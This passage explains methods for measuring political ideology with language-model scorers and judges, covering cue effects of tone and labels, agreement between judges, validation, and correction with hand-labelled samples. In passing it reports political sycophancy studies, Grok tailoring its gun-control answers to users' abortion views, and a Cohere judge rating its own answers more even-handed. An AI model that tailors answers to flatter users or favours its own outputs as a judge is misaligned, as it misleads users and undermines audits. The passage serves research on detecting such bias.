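Scoring more posts makes a false gap between groups look more certain without removing it. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error of the difference is 20 × √(2/n) for n posts per group. With 200 posts per group, the standard error is 2, and a 2-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 20,000, it is 0.2, and the same gap is ten standard errors from zero.

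A model's scores can correlate highly with human ratings even when tone distorts them. If tone were the only source of error here, the scores would still correlate with the correct ones at about 0.99.

Party labels can distort comparisons between groups more than tone does, because every post in one group has the label and no post in the other does. The 10-point party shifts in the earlier correlation example would make the parties appear 20 points further apart than their posts are. A cue that becomes more common over time can also be mistaken for a change in ideology. If exasperation makes scores more extreme instead of moving them left, two groups with balanced claims will have the right averages, but the more exasperated group will look more polarised.

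### A study of 62 million political Facebook posts

In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) used ideology scores to compare what different groups of Americans could see on the platform. They asked 1,115 users for the public pages and groups they followed, and collected 193 million posts, dated 2012 to 2023, from a sample of those pages. Llama 3.3 70B identified about 62 million political posts in English and Spanish and scored each from 0 (left) to 100 (right).

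Most political posts scored between 40 and 60. The posts available to Black users were further left than average, and those available to White users were further right. Users aged 18 to 24 had the most left-leaning posts on average, and users over 55 had posts right of centre. Women's posts were slightly further left than men's.

Zaman and colleagues checked the ideology scores by testing the model on two existing sets of political statements. It distinguished left-leaning from right-leaning statements with 98% accuracy in TwinViews-13k, which pairs opposing statements on the same topics. Its accuracy was 84.5% on statements from a Pew Research Center survey about the values of Harris and Trump supporters.

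These checks show that the model can separate left-wing statements from right-wing ones. They couldn't detect a shift of a few points, because a statement that moves from 20 to 15 is still on the left. Only statements near the middle would change sides, and most of the Facebook posts are near the middle. The checks also used statements written to express a political view, whereas a Facebook post may contain a joke, a news headline or a complaint.

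The researchers also did not compare the model's scores with human ratings separately for each group's posts. If the pages that older users follow are angrier, or name politicians more often, the model's average error could differ by age. The test statements were in English, so the researchers would not have noticed an error specific to Spanish posts. Such an error would probably affect the results for Hispanic users most.

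There is no evidence that any of this happened. The differences by ethnicity and age also match surveys of party support, so they are unlikely to be entirely false. Their size is less certain. Error could most easily explain the small gap between men and women. With a tone effect of -5, a 10-percentage-point difference in the share of exasperated posts would create a gap of half a point.

The findings also depend on how the researchers summarise the scores. When they counted only posts below 40 as left-leaning and above 60 as right-leaning, about 65% of the youngest users' partisan posts were right-leaning, even though this group's average score was the furthest left. Both results can be true, but because so many posts scored between 40 and 60, even a small shift in scores could move many of them across a cut-off.

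### Model judges in political-bias audits

Audits of political bias often use one language model to score other models' answers. Two models could therefore get different scores because they take different political positions or because they write differently.

In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to comment on short news items. Some prompts described the user's political type, included an opinion from the user, or did both. Three judges scored each comment from -10 (left) to +10 (right). Their prompts left out the user's political type and opinion, the most obvious cue that could have affected their scores.

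Three people then rated 100 of the comments, and their average ratings correlated with the judges' average scores at 0.626. All 100 came from the condition with both a description and an opinion, where the judges agreed with each other least, so the correlation may be higher across all the comments. Even so, a correlation of 0.626 allows large errors on individual comments.

The judges agreed less about how much a comment's score shifted than about the score itself. Rank correlations between pairs of judges were at least 0.91 for comments written without any information about the user, but ranged from 0.38 to 0.76 for the shift caused by a description and an opinion together. Some drop is normal, because subtracting one score from another removes much of the variation between news items but keeps the random error in both scores.

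Fu and colleagues assume that any bias in the judges stays about the same across conditions, so it cancels out when they subtract. A cue effect breaks this assumption if the cue is more common in one condition. For example, a judge might score heated right-wing answers 2 points too far to the right. If such answers make up 10% of the total when the user gives no opinion and 50% when the user gives one, the judge would add 0.8 points to the measured shift. That is too small to explain the largest shifts in the study, which reached 9 points, but it could change the ranking of models with similar results.

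### When two judges agree

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested how six AI systems respond to users who reveal different political views. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the position in each answer from 0 to 10. The two models' scores correlated at 0.923 across 16,076 answers on six topics, but at only 0.400 on gun control.

The low figure came mostly from one-word answers. Users asked whether people should have "free access to guns" and then pressed for a direct reply, and some systems answered only "Yes" or "No". The judges saw the answer and a scoring guide, but not the conversation. On a scale from 0 (unrestricted access) to 10 (near-total restriction), GPT-5.5 gave every "Yes" a 0 and nearly every "No" a 6, while Claude Opus 4.8 gave both a 5.

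The choice of judge affected one of the findings. According to GPT-5.5's scores, Grok adjusted its answers on guns to the user's views on abortion. Under Claude's scores, the effect was about a quarter as large and not statistically significant. Timoneda settled the question by counting words, which showed that Grok's answers did differ. Grok said "Yes" in 35% of its answers to strongly anti-abortion users and never to users who supported abortion rights.

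Disagreement between the judges exposed a problem here, but agreement is less informative because two judges can make the same mistake. Suppose one judge scores a calm claim 30 and its exasperated version 25, while another scores them 32 and 27. The judges differ by only 2 points each time and would correlate almost perfectly over many such pairs, yet the exasperated tone lowers both judges' scores by 5 points. No measure of agreement between the judges can reveal this shared effect, because it cancels out when one judge's scores are subtracted from the other's.

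Models may well share these effects, since they learn from similar text. All six models in Park and Kim's experiment shifted their scores for articles towards the reputation of the outlet named in the prompt. *PoliticsBench* (2026) reports a related case with three judge models from different companies, chosen because their political leanings differed. Their scores agreed closely (κ = 0.84–0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). But when they scored an answer that the researchers had written to be balanced, the average was 15.5 points left of zero, with a standard deviation of only 1.6. The answer itself may have leaned slightly left, so this one control can't establish how large the judges' lean is. It does show that judges can agree with each other and still differ from the researchers who designed the test.

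Agreement with human scorers is better evidence if those people don't react to the same cue. Timoneda hand-scored answers about abortion from an earlier pilot, and the judges' average score correlated with the hand scores at 0.74 across 145 answers. Those answers all came from one system and none argued for restricting abortion, so the check covers only part of the scale.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic grade political bias

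Both companies have published tests of political bias in which a language model grades the answers. These grades measure how fairly a model treats political questions rather than how left-wing or right-wing a text is, but a grader's sensitivity to wording would distort them in the same way.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five per topic that range from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 grades the answers for five kinds of bias, including presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side and amplifying the user's slant. OpenAI's models showed moderate bias on charged prompts and little on neutral ones, and charged liberal prompts had the largest effect.

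OpenAI checked the grader against reference answers written to be objective, but gives no figure for its agreement with people. The charged prompts test whether wording affects the model that answers, but not whether it affects the grader, which may score an answer as more biased just because it repeats a charged phrase. A simple check would be to give the grader the same answer twice, once with a calm prompt and once with a charged one. The score for amplifying the user's slant could reasonably change, but the score for expressing personal opinions should not.

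Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for help from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two answers are equally helpful. On a subsample, it agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time.

Agreement is high partly because most pairs are even-handed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's even-handedness scores averaged about 90% across the six models in the main test. Two graders who each marked a random 90% of pairs as even-handed would agree on 82% of all pairs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The 92% agreement is therefore about 10 percentage points higher than chance.

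Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* also examines why the graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer was polite but vague, while Claude marked the pair as uneven. Such checks are useful because they show the standard of fairness each grader applies.

Neither company reports a test that changes only the wording or tone of an answer and measures how the grade changes. That test would be worth doing because angry and fearful wording strongly affects model judges in experiments on answer quality. Two essays for opposing sides may differ in tone as well as in quality, and a grader that gives lower scores to one tone could rate the help as unequal because of tone alone.

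*Poli-Bias* (2026), an audit of answers about international conflicts, tested whether country identity affected its judges' scores. Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM-4.7 scored pairs of answers for bias, then rescored some of the pairs with the countries' identities masked. Masking had only a minor effect on the scores. This is much more direct evidence about the influence of country identity than agreement between the two judges, but the audit did not test the effect of tone.

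### Removing labels and emotional wording

Deleting the author's name, party and outlet is the simplest way to prevent these labels from affecting a score. It is safer than telling the model to ignore a label, which failed in the Austrian experiment. Researchers should delete the labels before any model processes the text, including one that only summarizes it.

Deletion doesn't remove clues in the text itself, such as slogans and hashtags. It can also remove information that a rater needs. Hiding the conversation from Timoneda's judges hid the user's politics, but it also hid the question that gave "Yes" its meaning. Raters may also need the names of the people a text discusses, so researchers should usually keep them.

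Another approach is to score every text under several labels and average the results. In an invented example, a text scores 54 under a Democratic label and 68 under a Republican one, for an average of 61. Its blind score, given without a label, is 60, so the average is 1 point too high. If the labels shift all texts by the same amounts, that extra point cancels out when the researcher compares two groups of texts. The 14-point gap between the labeled scores also measures how much the labels change the model's scores, which a blind score alone doesn't.

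Averaging scores across labels works less well when labels affect some texts more than others. If vague posts are more sensitive to labels and one group writes more of them, part of the error remains. Some labels are also implausible for some texts, and each extra label requires another round of scoring. Averaging across labels also doesn't remove any effect of tone.

To reduce the effect of tone, a researcher can have a model rewrite each post in neutral language before scoring it. In the opening example, a perfect rewrite would remove the -5 and the false gap it causes. But a model may soften the claim along with the anger. If the posts are left-wing and rewriting moves each exasperated post 2 points too far towards the centre, group A's average rises by 1.2 and group B's by 0.4. This creates a new false gap, with group A 0.8 points to the right of group B.

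Rewriting the calm posts as well means that any general side effects of rewriting affect both groups. People still need to compare some originals with their rewrites, because the model may soften angry claims more than calm ones.

### Repeating runs and using several models

Repeating a prompt averages out random variation between runs, but not a cue effect, because the cue is there in every run.

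In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) had three models rate the political bias and credibility of 47 news outlets, and repeated each prompt ten times at temperature 0. They analysed accuracy separately from consistency because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

Using several models as judges helps with errors specific to one of them. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), a judge model from the company Cohere rated its own answers 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than two other judges did. Gemini rated its own answers about half a point lower than the other judges did. Using only the Cohere model as judge would not have revealed its bias toward its own answers.

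Averaging can't remove an error that all the models make. If tone moves three models' scores by -2, -5 and -8, their average still moves by -5. Averaging also fails sometimes when every judge is wrong in a different way. When users in Timoneda's study asked whether Nazism was evil and pressed for a direct answer, many systems replied "Yes". The correct score was 10, the strongest condemnation, but in many cases one judge gave 5 and the other 0, which averages to 2.5. Timoneda corrected these scores by rescoring the answers in context.

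Reporting each judge's results separately shows which findings depend on the judge. In the written answers of *Framing the Narrative*, the average effect was significant and in the same direction for all 60 combinations of model, type of framing and judge. But the share of answers that switched sides, which is a count based on a cut-off, depended on the judge. For the three closed models, contested terms reversed 0.6% of answers according to one judge and 11.3% according to another.

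### Correcting averages with a hand-labelled sample

None of the remedies so far guarantees that the remaining error is equal across groups. A random sample of human ratings can correct the group averages without anyone knowing what caused the error. For each group, the researcher adds the average gap between human and model scores in the sample to the model's average for all posts:

corrected average = average model score for all posts + average of (human score − model score) in the sample

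Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning, two recent methods for using machine predictions in research, build on the same idea.

In the opening example, suppose that people rate 400 randomly chosen posts from each group.

| | Group A | Group B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average model score, all posts | 47.0 | 49.0 | -2.0 |
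| Average human score minus model score, 400 posts per group | +3.1 | +0.9 | +2.2 |
| Corrected average | 50.1 | 49.9 | +0.2 |

The false gap has almost disappeared. The corrected result is less precise, however, because it depends on 400 posts per group. If the gaps between human and model scores have a standard deviation of 12, and the model has scored so many posts that its own averages are almost exact, the standard error of the corrected difference is

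12 × √(2/400) ≈ 0.85

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about -1.5 to +1.9. This no longer supports the claim of a 2-point difference, but it doesn't rule out a real difference of 1 point. Human ratings alone, with a standard deviation of 20, would need about 1,100 posts per group to reach the same standard error, so using the model's scores reduces the hand labelling by nearly two-thirds.

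The correction has to be calculated separately for each group. A researcher who pooled all 800 posts would find an average gap of 2.0 and add it to both groups' scores, which would give 49 and 51 and leave the false difference of 2 points unchanged.

The sample also has to be random, because clear examples chosen by hand will usually contain smaller errors than the full collection. If the researcher samples some kinds of post more often, such as angry ones, each post must be weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. To estimate the share of posts above a cut-off, the researcher codes each human and model score as 1 if it is above the cut-off and 0 if it isn't, then applies the same formula.

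This method moves the model's average towards the human raters' average, so it also reproduces any mistakes that the raters share. If exasperation moves the raters' scores by -2, the corrected groups will still appear 0.8 points apart on average. Raters should see posts without the author's identity and be told to score the claim, not the tone. The correction fixes only averages, so it doesn't make any single post's score more accurate. Fine-tuning the model on the same labels could improve individual scores, but it wouldn't ensure that the remaining errors are equal across groups.

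Collecting four hundred ratings per group takes little work compared with scoring 62 million posts. In a study like the Facebook one, these ratings would directly test the study's comparison, using the same kind of text and the same groups.

### What a study should report

A study should state whether its scores measure the text or the author, and print the full prompt, including any name, party or outlet given to the model. It should also give the exact model version. Finally, it should report the share of texts that the model left unscored in each group, because a group can appear to move left just because the model skips more of its right-wing posts.

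The most useful validation figure is the average signed difference between model and human scores within each group, with its confidence interval. Readers also need to know how the researchers chose the validation texts and whether the human raters could see who wrote them. If a study has a hand-labelled sample, it should report both the original and the corrected averages. If it uses several judges, it should report the results for each one.

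If a known cue differs between the groups, the researchers should measure its effect on some of their own texts, using counterfactual pairs and a control edit. They should give the effect separately for left-wing and right-wing claims. Where they can't run that experiment, they can still calculate how large the effect would have to be to explain their result:

cue effect needed = observed difference / difference in the share of posts with the cue

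If two groups' shares of exasperated posts differ by 40 percentage points, tone alone could explain a 2-point gap in their average scores only if exasperation shifted a post's score by an average of 2 / 0.4 = 5 points, which is quite possible. For a 15-point gap, the average shift would have to be 37.5 points, so tone alone would be an unlikely explanation.
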